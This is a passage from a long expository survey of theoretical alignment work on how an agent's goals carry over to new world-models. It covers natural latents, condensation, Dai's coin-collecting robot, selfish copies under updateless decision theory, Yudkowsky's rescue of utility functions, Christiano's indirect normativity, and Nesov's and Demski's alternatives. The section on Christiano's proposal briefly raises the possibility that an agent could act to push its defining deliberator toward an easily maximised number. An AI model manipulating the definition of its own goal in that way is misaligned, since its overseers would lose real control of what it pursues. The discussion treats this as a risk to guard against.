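| 3 | 0.138 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits |

The kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent when each batch has nine flips, but there is no exact natural latent when each batch has only one. Only a constant could be determined with certainty from either flip alone, and a constant does not explain the 0.32 bits of information that the flips share.

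The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same joint probabilities to X1 and X2, and that each of their latents satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is enough because the two batches are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain any information they share. Alice's latent can be read from either batch, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent determines it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X1 itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, since X1 can't vary once it is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2.

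The approximate version allows for small errors. Suppose Bob's latent leaves a dependence of δ bits between the observables, and each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ δ + 2ε.

If each batch has nine flips and Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, the bound is about 0.01 bits. Even if Bob has never thought about kinds of coin and his latent is, for instance, the number of heads in the first batch, Alice's latent can be recovered from it almost perfectly.

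Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. The majority isn't a natural latent, though, because the two batches are still correlated once the majority is known.

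Temperature is a better candidate. In a gas at equilibrium, widely separated regions have the same temperature, and their detailed states are otherwise nearly independent. Any new theory that explains the same correlations should therefore contain something from which we can calculate temperature. This is encouraging for de Blanc's example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature while its model of physics changes.

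The theorem's implications for diamond are less clear. Any chip of a stone reveals whether the stone is diamond, and this accounts for much of what the chips have in common. The concept of diamond as a substance might therefore carry over to a new theory. But the amount of diamond in the universe isn't a natural latent, because counting the diamond in one half doesn't reveal how much is in the other. The maximiser would still need a rule for adding up amounts. The theorem also doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. "Diamond" and "diamond made of carbon-12" might both be natural latents, and the original goal doesn't show which one the programmers wanted.

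### Condensation

Natural latents concern what all the observables have in common. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with whole systems of concepts, some of them relevant to only a few observations. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitors ask. Information relevant to two answers belongs in one notebook with both tags, since otherwise the clerk would sometimes have to fetch it twice.

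Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog" or "hammer" and "saw". The three words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Kirchner compares three ways of storing them:

| Words asked about | Information in the answer | Each word stored separately | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared only by words 2 and 3 |
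| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The system that files the topic under all three words is the only one that never fetches more than necessary. Eisenstat calls such a system a perfect condensation. Here the topic is also an exact natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

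*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) sets out Eisenstat's main results. In a perfect condensation, each variable that a concept is relevant to determines the concept by itself. If two people perfectly condense the same variables, their concepts correspond in bundles, each made up of a concept and all the broader ones that cover the same variables. Each bundle in either system determines the matching bundle in the other. Gillen and Chiang prove that any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. They also show that the agreement between two exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

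Exact condensations are rare, so the theory's usefulness depends on its approximate results. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, describes "almost perfect" condensations, in which any sufficiently large group of relevant observations nearly determines a concept. If the concepts within each of two such systems cover clearly different groups of observations, the two systems' concepts should match one to one. Without that separation, a small set of concepts in one system still determines each concept in the other. Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases, where each observation might be the sum of two rolls. He calls it somewhat artificial and wants better examples. A random walk, which people can divide into intervals at different points, seems to allow only the weaker match.

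Kirchner used Eisenstat's score to compare methods for extracting concepts from small language models, but did not test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts. Demski notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed. He also points out that dividing the data into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on it.

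### Applying the theorems to the list

These theorems are about people who describe the same world, but the programs on an updateless agent's list are different worlds and need not share any observables. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging contains a bank balance and a coin, while a program for the Game of Life contains a grid of cells. Wentworth and Lorell's first assumption, that both models give the same probabilities to the same observables, has no clear meaning for such a pair.

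The agent's own inputs are a poor choice of shared observables because programs on the list will usually disagree about how likely those inputs are. Suppose an agent distinguishes two kinds of coin and values the kind that favours heads, but one of its programs contains only fair coins. Nothing in that program corresponds to the distinction, and the theorem provides no substitute. Restricting the list to programs that agree about the inputs would be a form of updating. It would also exclude programs that never call the agent, such as the one where Omega only predicts what the agent would do.

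The theorems could still help within a single program. Suppose the agent has matched some of the program's variables with observables in the model that defines its goal, and the program and the model give those observables the same probabilities. If the goal refers to a natural latent over the observables, any latent that explains their correlations in the program will determine that natural latent. This approach can also show when a translation has no guarantee, whereas de Blanc's method always returns a best map. For example, de Blanc's agent wants a lamp to be on in a room it can't see into. No observable determines the lamp's state, so that state fails the redundancy condition.

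Many world programs produce a single history with no randomness, so they don't supply the probabilities that these theorems need. Researchers have therefore begun to restate both theories for strings of bits. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* notes that no natural latent exists over most sets of strings. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a problem with a random string in which 70% of the digits are ones. Ideally, one notebook would record the 70% and each digit would have its own notebook. But a notebook must hold at least one whole bit, while each digit carries only about 0.88 bits, so 1,000 digits would take 1,000 bits instead of about 881. The system has to either leave out the 70% or group the digits, in which case answering a question about one digit requires reading its whole group.

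### Encouraging models to use the goal's terms

The programmers might instead try to ensure that every model contains the goal's concepts in a recognisable form. Arbital suggests writing hypotheses in a language of objects, causes and categories. If the simplest successful model already had a category for diamond, a search program could look for things joined to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement, and could run again whenever the model changed. But the language would still have to be able to express any computable environment. Arbital warns that the most natural hypothesis might then be a model of another program that simulates the environment, much like AIXI-atomic's giant computer.

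The commenter who thought that Kosoy's glider maximiser only moved the difficulty elsewhere proposed that the programmers instead add a ready-made Game of Life simulator to the machine that runs the hypotheses. A model that predicts a Game of Life could call this simulator instead of containing its own, which would make the model shorter and give it more weight. To find gliders in the universe, one would examine how the best model used the simulator.

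The commenter admitted that a model loses little by including its own simulator instead of calling the supplied one, especially if the real game differs slightly from the standard one, for instance because of cosmic rays. If including a simulator takes 60 bits and calling the supplied one takes 15, calling it saves only 45 bits, and instructions for correcting a few faults could take up that many. A model that simulates every particle in the universe might not need a separate Game of Life simulator, because the game would appear in its output whenever the simulated computer ran it.

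The commenter suggested two further incentives but said both had serious flaws. One is to make the supplied simulator faster than any that a model could write for itself. This helps only if slow models lose weight, which they don't under the universal prior. The other is to give the simulator information about the state of the game that models can't get otherwise. But the programmers would need that information themselves, so they would already have to know where the game was in the real world. They can't know this for every world on an updateless agent's list.

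An updateless agent would have a further problem, because it doesn't select a single best model. Its list would include programs that call the simulator and others that produce the same history without it. If only calls to the simulator counted as gliders, and the shortest program that made those calls was 30 bits longer than the shortest that didn't, the gliders in that history would get about a billionth of the weight they would otherwise have.

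## The coin-collecting robot and the objects of human values

Unlike diamonds and gliders, human values have no exact definition, but people already act on them and have a model of the world in which those values make sense. In a 2012 post, Dai argued that human values may depend on objects that physics doesn't contain. If they do, it may be hard to use people's model to decide which worlds belong on an updateless agent's list and what counts as good in each.

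He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects that obey something like school physics, plus some simple psychology for people and pets. Its utility function is defined over this model and works well until a prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it returns an error when given the new model, and the robot crashes.

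Dai thinks human values are defined over a similar model, in which Self, Other People and Dumb Matter are basic kinds of thing. The innate human model that Kosoy wanted to use instead of the Game of Life is much the same. In such a model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and people's preferences depend on that label, which is missing from a list of particles and their velocities.

People don't crash when they learn physics, because they keep the old model, along with the values defined over it, and add rules for using physics for particular purposes. A doctor can use X-rays to find a fracture while still thinking of the patient as a person in pain, without deciding which motions of particles constitute the pain. Dai calls this arrangement rather clever. One commenter had learned that apples are made of atoms and still had no difficulty eating them. Another asked for a serious moral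 problem that the old model causes today, and the reply was the question of when a fetus, a baby or an animal becomes capable of pain that matters morally.

Dai expects the patch to fail in a future where minds have unfamiliar designs, where one person may have a vast number of copies, or where people merge into groups with no clear boundaries. A commenter mentioned people who want to give everyone's views equal weight. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents want a new road, and one of the 400 opponents makes 300 copies of herself. If each copy gets a vote, the road now loses 700 to 600. Until then, counting minds and counting people had always given the same result, so people's past judgements don't show which of the two they valued. An updateless agent can't put off the question until copying becomes possible, because some programs on its list already contain copies.

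### Whether a principled translation exists

To deal with such cases properly, people would have to adopt a model based on physics and translate their values into it. Dai asked why people assume this can be done. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, so they would accept only a principled translation. But evolution put the everyday model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate it. In that case, if other approaches to moral philosophy also fail, Dai thought nihilism would be a legitimate response. He also hoped that a single algorithm for moving between ontologies might solve many ethical problems at once.

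A commenter replied that people's values already concern the real world. Some process m takes the world w and produces a person's mental model, m(w), and another process v judges that model. Putting them together gives

V(w) = v(m(w)),

which is a value for the world itself, whatever the world is made of. The robot's camera and recognition software similarly turn light reflected from metal into an object called "coin". If the prankster had left those parts connected to the utility function, the robot could have gone on collecting change.

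This shows that the old values still have meaning, but it makes them depend on how the person perceives the world. A chocolate coin in gold foil is worth as much as a real one if the robot's software can't tell them apart, just as a perfectly faked rescue satisfies an agent that values only its own inputs. The formula also needs a perceiver, so there is no m in a world program that contains nobody like the person, and there are a thousand m's if the program contains a thousand copies of her. One could instead ask her to judge a description of each world, but someone would first have to write the description in terms she understands, which is the translation that was missing.

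Another commenter thought the problem had too many solutions. Many translations would have the robot collect coins in the house it was built for and would differ only in what it does elsewhere. The commenter doubted that adding further reasonable requirements would ever narrow these to one, unless uniqueness was itself a requirement.

*Ontological Crises* (2018) gives an example. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI that cares only about people who exist now, then dies before correcting it. By the time people from Earth have settled other galaxies, the AI is using the theory of relativity, in which observers who move differently disagree about what is happening "now" in a distant place. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a difference in speed of 30 kilometres per second shifts "now" by about 250 years. Suppose a child will be born there in 100 years, by Earth's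 clocks. Several translations of the AI's goal are available:

| Who counts as existing now | Does the child count today? |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone already born in the AI's own frame of reference | Not if the AI is at rest on these clocks, but yes if it is moving towards the galaxy at 30 km/s |
| Anyone already born in one standard frame | It depends on the frame chosen |
| Anyone whose birth the AI could already have observed | No, and not for another 2.5 million years |
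| Anyone whose birth the AI can no longer affect | Yes, along with everyone born there in the next 2.5 million years |

The post also considers valuing people whenever they live, or guessing what the programmer would have wanted after giving up the original view. It describes all six options as somewhat counterintuitive. Using the AI's own frame stays closest to the programmer's words, but two copies of the AI that agree on every fact could then disagree by centuries about when someone starts to matter.

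So many translations can exist without any of them being principled. The commenter's point removes the worry that nothing could satisfy the old values, but Dai's case for nihilism was about people who refuse to choose a translation arbitrarily, and the point doesn't help them.

A third commenter thought Dai had chosen the easier half of the problem. Coins aren't fundamental, but they are real, so some description in terms of particles must identify them. If everything a person values is real, their values can in principle be restated in fundamental terms. The harder case is a value that refers to something that doesn't exist, and free will may be an example.

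LessWrong's example of an ontological crisis in a person, a believer's loss of faith, is of this harder kind. Dai doubted that it was much of a crisis, since people and matter remain in the believer's model of the world and only the number of gods changes, to zero. But a small change in the model can have a large effect on the values. One participant considered a believer who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. If she thinks that working on a holy day raises the risk of displeasure by one in a billion, no earthly benefit can make up for it. Her other preferences would rarely have affected her choices before she lost her faith, but afterward she has to rely on them for every choice.

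The commenter is right that a description of coins must exist for our world, though it may be hard to find. Goals about things that don't exist may be less of a problem for an updateless agent. If its list of programs covers all of mathematics, some of them contain gods, and a goal about gods is still meaningful in those programs. An agent in a world without gods can mostly ignore those programs, because its choices barely affect them. But if it cared about gods above everything else, it would have to pursue even the most roundabout way of influencing them.

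### Two copies that each want the prize

Dai thought selfishness might be another ontological crisis. A person can be selfish simply by treating the object labelled "Self" in her model differently from the rest. A model made of particles has no such object, so an agent using one would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself. Even a perfect description wouldn't be enough to identify the agent if two things in the world fit it.

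Suppose an agent has been copied. One copy wakes in a room marked "left" and the other in a room marked "right". Each can take a prize worth 1 or send the other copy a prize worth 2. An updateless agent chooses one policy for both rooms:

| Policy | Left copy gets | Right copy gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both take | 1 | 1 |
| Left takes, right sends | 3 | 0 |
| Left sends, right takes | 0 | 3 |
| Both send | 2 | 2 |

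If each copy wants prizes only for itself, both will take, because sending gains the sender nothing. An updateless agent won't choose this policy under any sensible utility function. Its utility function U ranks whole histories, in this case pairs of amounts. If U is higher when either copy gets more, it ranks "both send" above "both take". If U counts only the left copy's prizes, the right copy works for the left one. The agent would choose "both take" only if U rated 1 each at least as highly as 2 each, and neither copy wants that.

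A selfish utility function would need a second input specifying which copy is evaluating the history, so that the same history could be worth 3 to one copy and nothing to the other. Dai's function has no such input, so UDT excludes indexical values by assumption. Selfish values cover only part of one world, unlike nosy values, which extend to worlds other than their own.

An updateless agent already looks for the parts of a program that depend on its choice, but this doesn't give it a marker for "me", because both rooms depend on that choice equally. A commenter on Dai's 2012 post added that something can depend on a person's decision and still be too different from her to have a special place in her values. The predictor in counterfactual mugging depends on what the agent would do, but nobody's selfishness extends to the predictor's welfare.

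An agent that is about to be copied has a reason to get rid of its selfishness first, which is what Dai means when he says that indexical values aren't reflectively consistent. One could conclude that selfishness is a mistake. A participant in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* pointed out that non-indexical values aren't reflectively consistent either if the agent updates on what it sees. Such an agent would also want to change itself before Omega tosses the coin. But it can become updateless without changing its values, whereas the selfish agent has to give up some of what it wants.

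Someone else in the discussion suggested that a copy should serve the interests of the original. If the left copy is the original, the policy is "left takes, right sends", and a copy that accepts the rule has no reason to depart from that policy. Another participant doubted that there is always an original, since both copies could come from a scan of a body that no longer exists. The first participant then proposed asking which copy the original would have named as its successor. This gives a definite answer if the original considered the question in advance, but it still doesn't describe the right copy's wish to have the prize for itself.

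Kosoy compared the conflict between copies to the conflict between a person's present and future selves. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but after the 30 days, they would rather have $100 at once than wait another day for $110. She accepted that such conflicts may be part of human psychology, but thought a rational agent should resolve them by negotiating with itself. For the two copies, the result would be "both send". The argument works if the agent makes the bargain before it is copied, but an agent that wakes up in the left room without having made one has no selfish reason to act as if it had.

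Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, allows an agent to care only about its own observations, but any copies of the agent then value each other equally. The theory also has trouble with bad experiences. One way to reconcile it with human values, which she doesn't like at all, is to accept that lives worse than death don't matter and that only the best-off copy of a person counts. The agent would then prefer giving one copy 3 and the other nothing to giving them 2 each.

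How to count copies also affects which bets the agent should take, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the same discussion, Dai said he knew of no good reason to think that anthropic reasoning isn't a matter of preference. He added that this doesn't solve the problem until someone shows which preferences are right, or that there is no fact about which are right, and that people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems.

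### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky takes a more optimistic view of ontological crises in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He proposes that if something we value, X, turns out to be made of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not only to feel warm. They learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because they think there was never any heat, or they could conclude that the hot water in front of them really is hot and that its heat consists of this motion. Yudkowsky argues that "there is no such thing as heat" is partly a judgement about value, although it sounds like a discovery. People who make this judgement assume that warmth can be valuable only if it is one of the basic ingredients of physics, but nobody was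 entitled to expect physics to match human mental pictures so neatly.

He doesn't claim that logic requires the rescue. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is someone who values the motion of particles. His argument is for people who are still confused and have to settle on one or the other. He thinks it wouldn't be sensible for them to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This only partly answers Dai's nihilist, because it gives a reason to prefer some translation to none, while Dai's worry was that any particular translation would be arbitrary.

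Yudkowsky suggests choosing a translation by asking what a person would have valued if she had always known the truth and nobody had encouraged her to panic about it. For example, people who grow up knowing what heat is will presumably still like warm rooms. If one word covered two things, such as the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers, people may value both after the rescue or change their minds about one.

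The approach also lets people revise their own reasoning. If they had decided that the good thing about warmth was caloric, they can drop that theory and start again from the feeling of warmth, rather than search physics for whatever most resembles a fluid. A believer who defined goodness as what God wants can likewise return to the feelings that came before the definition. Dai's robot can't do this because it has no feelings about coins underlying its utility function.

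How far back to go is less clear. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that property is made of atoms, some of which she exchanges with the air at every breath. She could keep her theory and say that people own changing collections of atoms, or start again from her feelings about ownership and desert. Her theory didn't rest on a factual mistake, so she probably wouldn't want it discarded. But people's moral theories are often incoherent or cruel, while some of the best ones, such as the belief that everyone has rights, may have arisen partly from false beliefs. Yudkowsky leaves open which theories to preserve.

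The rescue therefore assumes that someone has already found the Y that makes up X, which is the problem of ontology identification. It also assumes that people's feelings favour one Y over the others. Both assumptions are reasonable for heat, but not for the word "me" in a world with copies. People who had grown up with copying might care about all their copies equally, or only about the one in the room, and asking what they would have taken for granted doesn't tell us which. Someone would also have to carry out a rescue for every program on an updateless agent's list, including programs in which nothing like a human could have grown up.

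This section starts from a further assumption, taken from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, that what is right is what a person's present way of deciding would lead to if she knew more, considered more arguments and understood herself better. Yudkowsky uses this idea to rescue the word "should" as well, and then says we should rescue our values. He admits one could call this circular, but thinks one could equally call it self-consistent.

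### Leaving the definition to idealised deliberation

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to define utility without first working out any translation. The title of his 2012 essay, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would arrive at it. Christiano thought his version was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an agent pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

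The definition has several steps:

1. Record what a person sees and how she responds.
2. Take the simplest model that fits the record.
3. Place the model in an imagined environment with enormous computing power and as much time as it needs.
4. Let it deliberate about what is good, with whatever help it decides to build.
5. Define utility as the number it finally outputs.

The agent only has to estimate what this process would output, not run it. People reason in the same way about digits of pi that nobody has computed.

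This utility function has no inputs, so nobody has to specify whether its domain is particles, people or sequences of bits. It is a single number, fixed by its definition, like the probability P(A) that the string maximiser tries to increase. The agent can influence it through logical consequences. For example, the deliberator might simulate many universes, find the agent in them and base the number on how well people fare there.

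A participant in the LessWrong discussion warned that if the output depends on what the agent would do, the agent might act to make the deliberator choose a number that is easy to increase. The replies were that the deliberator should at first neither take input from the agent nor simulate it, and should do either only once she has the knowledge and power to do so safely. This precaution seems right, but it can't be permanent, because if the deliberator never considers what the agent does, the agent can't affect the number and every action is equally good.

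The proposal also assumes that the simplest model behaves like the person. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argues that the complexity of minds helps here, because a slightly wrong model makes wrong predictions and observations soon rule it out. That is convincing for ordinary situations, but nobody has observed how a person behaves after a thousand years alone with an unlimited computer, and two models that agree on the whole record could predict different behaviour in that case. Christiano also says that the boxed model was never really necessary, and that the more important idea is to see what a person would do in a favourable environment. That idea still assumes that the person is capable enough to begin with, as a village fool presumably wouldn't be, and that her deliberation eventually settles on good conclusions.

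Christiano later raised a more basic concern, that an agent might be capable enough to gain power over the world but still unable to work out much about such an abstract definition. He had hoped that the agent would learn about the deliberator by watching people or asking them. To do so, it must treat the people around it as evidence about a mathematical object, which seems to require a prior over worlds such as the universal prior. A newer version of his proposal instead defines utility through predictions about people living in the real world under the AI's protection.

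In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson have since written a related goal as mathematics, with what they believe are most of the critical details. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends such goals against the objection that nobody could ever compute them. On this view, the definition only has to point to human values, and an AI will learn what those values are as part of its model of the world.

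Indirect normativity could even supply the list itself. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano starts from the utility of a possible world, defined as how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection. To use this definition, an agent would need weights over worlds and an account of what it means to suppose that it takes some action. He therefore suggests defining the value of an action directly, as how good he would judge the action to be after such reflection. He could then work out the weights and the decision theory during that reflection.

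He adds that the deliberator would need to be wise enough to foresee the consequences of each action at least as well as the agent can. He doesn't think this is a serious obstacle, since the process must already be wise enough to trust with the whole future. His main reservation is that advanced systems may turn out to be organised around the value of worlds, and valuing actions might then be an unsatisfactory substitute.

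The need for a list then passes from the agent to the deliberator. To decide whether the agent should pay Omega after the coin has landed on the side where Omega asks for money, she has to work out how much the other world matters and whether the prediction there depends on the agent's answer. Dai's formula left these questions to the programmer. The deliberator has far more time to think about them, and the agent can act on its best guess about her conclusion in the meantime. But there may be no principled translation, as Dai suggests, in which case more time won't help her find one.

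The example with the two copies shows a different limit. The process outputs one number for each world or action, and both copies try to increase it. The deliberator can choose between "both send" and "left takes, right sends", but she can't make each copy want the prize for itself.

### Dai's later view

In the discussion of his 2023 post, Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and people didn't yet know how long the remaining problems would stay open. He was no longer sure it was on the right track. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

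*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which Dai posted in November 2025, collects the problems he has spent years trying to make clear to other people. The list includes probability theory, decision theory, metaethics and metaphilosophy. UDT appears in a separate group of specific ideas that have problems, next to Solomonoff induction and coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal for AI that corresponds to Yudkowsky's account of what is right. Most entries are short headings with links to older posts, and none gives a solution. Dai found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about getting the relevant people to understand all the problems. One source of hope he mentioned was that future AI advisers might understand them, if they turn out to be good enough at philosophy.

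## Nesov's and Demski's alternatives to a list of programs

Vladimir Nesov and Abram Demski each argued that an agent doesn't need a list of world programs. Nesov would replace the list with axioms that define a single number, the actual utility. Demski would have the agent assign values to events it can think about, without describing a complete world.

### Controlling a program that has no parameters

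Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, starts by asking what the agent in Dai's theory could be choosing when the world program takes no input. A control problem normally has a variable to adjust and a formula for how the outcome depends on it. A program without input has no such variable, and its code completely determines its output.

His example is Newcomb's problem, which resembles Drescher's transparent-boxes case except that the agent can't see into the large box. Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, had written the problem as a program called world(). It uses a second program, agent(), which returns 1 for taking the large box alone and 2 for taking both:

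1. Put $1,000 in the small box.
2. Run agent(). Put $1,000,000 in the large box if the answer is 1, and leave it empty if the answer is 2.
3. Run agent() again. Return the contents of the large box, and add the contents of the small box if the answer is 2.

Since agent() has no parameters either, the two calls to it don't introduce a variable, though they look as if they do. Replacing each call with the agent's code leaves one long program with one fixed output.

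In a variant called world2(), the second step runs a different program, agent2(), which gives the same answer as agent() but may not otherwise resemble it. An agent that thinks it controls only the third step will treat the contents of the large box as fixed. So it will take both boxes for the extra $1,000, and end up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Nesov concludes that a problem statement shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the agent. Writing the world as a function of the agent's action is harmful because it draws attention to the labelled input and away from the predictor. He recommends filling in every parameter, forgetting where the pieces were joined, and leaving the agent to find the dependencies itself. The programmer would then not have to choose between writing S and S1 inside the predictor, the choice that troubled Drescher. The program needn't mention the agent by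 name, because the agent controls both steps if it can prove that the programs they run are equivalent to itself.

Nesov calls this ambient control because the agent acts through every part of the program that depends on its decision rather than from one location.

### Choosing by proof

An agent can control a fixed output because it doesn't yet know what the output is. It also doesn't know what it will decide, but it can make a statement about its own decision true by deciding accordingly. Nesov's agent therefore looks for proofs of statements such as these:

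- If agent() = 1, then world2() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000.

He calls such statements moral arguments. When its time runs out, the agent takes the action for which it has proved the best outcome, in this case taking only the large box.

In logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Once the agent takes one box, "if it takes two, it gets 1,000" is true only for that reason, and would be just as true with a billion in place of 1,000. The method would fail if the agent could prove the statement with a billion. If it proved early on that it would take one box, it could then prove that taking two would bring a billion. It would therefore take two, contradicting its earlier proof. So an agent that reasons soundly can't prove what it will do while it still has time to use the proof.

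A commenter asked in 2012 what stops the agent from ruling out an action through a proof by contradiction. Nesov answered with an extra rule that makes the agent take any action it proves it won't take. Any such proof would then have a false conclusion, so none can exist unless the agent's reasoning is faulty.

*Ambient Decision Theory*, a reference entry Nesov wrote with others, describes the approach as a variant of UDT that replaces Dai's mathematical intuition with first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. This gives a precise method in place of a placeholder, but only where the agent can find proofs. Suppose a $1 ticket pays $10 if the 10^100th decimal digit of π is even. An agent that gives this a probability of one half should buy the ticket, for an average gain of $4. Nesov's agent can prove only that buying leaves it either $9 richer or $1 poorer, so it has no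 definite outcome to compare with keeping the dollar. One commenter thought the most pressing question was how to handle worlds too complicated for such proofs, and suggested that the agent would need some way to reason with uncertain proofs.

### Preference as axioms

In a follow-up a month later, Nesov dropped the requirement that the world be a program. The agent starts with a mathematical theory such as ZFC and adds two symbols, A for its actual action and U for its actual utility. The agent's own program supplies the axioms that define A. A separate group of axioms defines U, and Nesov calls this group the agent's preference. The agent then searches for theorems of the form

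if A = X, then U = Y,

and takes the action X with the highest Y.

U is a single number, unlike Dai's utility function, which takes a vector of histories. A commenter thought a function would capture preference better than a program, because many programs compute the same function. Nesov replied that a program with no parameters computes only a constant, and that what matters is how the program defines the constant, not its value. For example, "the output of world2()" and "ten to the sixth power" both equal 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box, but the agent can control only the first. The commenter also worried that an agent with limited resources might be able to prove things about one program that it couldn't prove about an equivalent one. Nesov's answer doesn't remove this worry, since such an agent's decision could depend on how its preference is written.

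Possible worlds become by-products of the proofs. An agent that takes one box can prove that taking two would yield $1,000, although world2() doesn't return 1,000. Nobody has to describe that world beforehand or assign it a utility.

The agent also derives its utility function instead of starting with one. For Nesov, a utility function is a function F for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can work out F(X) for every possible action X. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. A constant function that always equals U would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the agent doesn't know the value of U. Any two functions that satisfy both conditions must give the same value for every action. Otherwise the agent could prove two different utilities for the same action, and from that contradiction it could prove any other value for that utility too.

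This is an elegant account of how a decision affects what an agent cares about. It doesn't make the contents of the list unnecessary, as counterfactual mugging shows. Nesov suggests treating the agent's choice as a rule for responding to observations, which it adopts without regard to what it has observed. To get Dai's answer, the axioms would have to define utility as

U = ½ · P("heads") + ½ · P("tails"),

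where each P is the final balance. The agent can then prove that paying is the better rule. It still needs both world programs and both weights, but they are now inside the definition of U.

### Where the axioms come from

In the 2010 exchange about the weights of quantum branches, Nesov explained why he had stopped limiting preference to programs. He had assumed, as Dai did, that any preference could be expressed in terms of how programs behave, since a preference has to determine what the agent's own program does. Once he treated the consequences of a decision as logical theories, the structures those theories describe no longer had to be programs, and he wrote that "we can't assume a priori what preference talks about". If someone's values concern something other than programs, there may be no general method for restating them in terms of programs. The agent might have to work on the restatement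 while making decisions, when it can't be finished beforehand.

His opponent thought that preferences about abstractions, especially infinite ones, were bound to cause trouble because they would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. These problems include Gödel's results about unprovable statements and disputes over which axioms to add to set theory.

The continuum hypothesis shows how this could affect a decision. The hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and ZFC can neither prove nor refute it. Suppose an agent's axioms set U to 1 if the agent correctly says whether the hypothesis is true, and to 0 otherwise. U is then 1 in some structures that satisfy ZFC and 0 in others, whichever answer the agent gives, so the agent can't prove a utility for either answer. The programmers could add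 an axiom that settles the hypothesis, but they would then be choosing the agent's answer for it.

Nesov agreed that the prospect was scary. He had hoped to avoid it by sticking to programs, but his investigation led him back to the harder problem. He expected that someone would eventually have to find a simpler approach that avoids the machinery of set theory and the variety of possible logics.

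His opponent also pointed out that there is no standard way to weight all mathematical structures, or even a clean definition of "all structures". Nesov answered that a logical theory can describe a whole class of structures without listing them, and that the weights are part of preference. He hoped to find a fairly standard procedure for extracting an agent's preference from its program.

That would be a good source of axioms, but Nesov didn't have the procedure, and extraction alone wouldn't be enough. Axioms extracted from Dai's coin-collecting robot would concern coins. If the robot's model were made of particles, it couldn't prove that any action led to more coins without a further axiom about which particles form a coin. Finding that axiom is the translation problem again. The agent also couldn't correct a bad axiom by observation. Nesov holds that preference is unchanging, and that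 a formal agent can learn about its own preference only by working out more of what the axioms imply.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

A decade later, Demski (2020) questioned whether preferences should concern complete worlds in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argued against a view he calls reductive utility, which assumes that a world is a complete physical description of the universe, that utility is a function of worlds, and that a program can compute that function. On this view, someone who cares about beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can detect them in a description of particles.

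Demski prefers a theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It starts with events, which are propositions the agent can consider, such as "there is a picnic" or "it rains". The agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". A complete world would be an event that settles every question. The theory doesn't need such events, and its axioms assume that one can always add more detail. Tables and quarks have the same status, because the agent infers both from its experience.

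Each event E has a probability P(E) and a utility U(E). If A is any other event, the two parts of E must average out to the whole:

U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E).

For example, suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.1 to a picnic in the rain and 0.3 to a dry picnic, and values them at 2 and 10. It then values a picnic at (0.2 + 3)/0.4 = 8. The agent could also start by valuing a picnic at 8 and a rainy one at 2, and work out that a dry one is worth 10. Under reductive utility, the agent has to start with the values of complete worlds and derive all other values from them.

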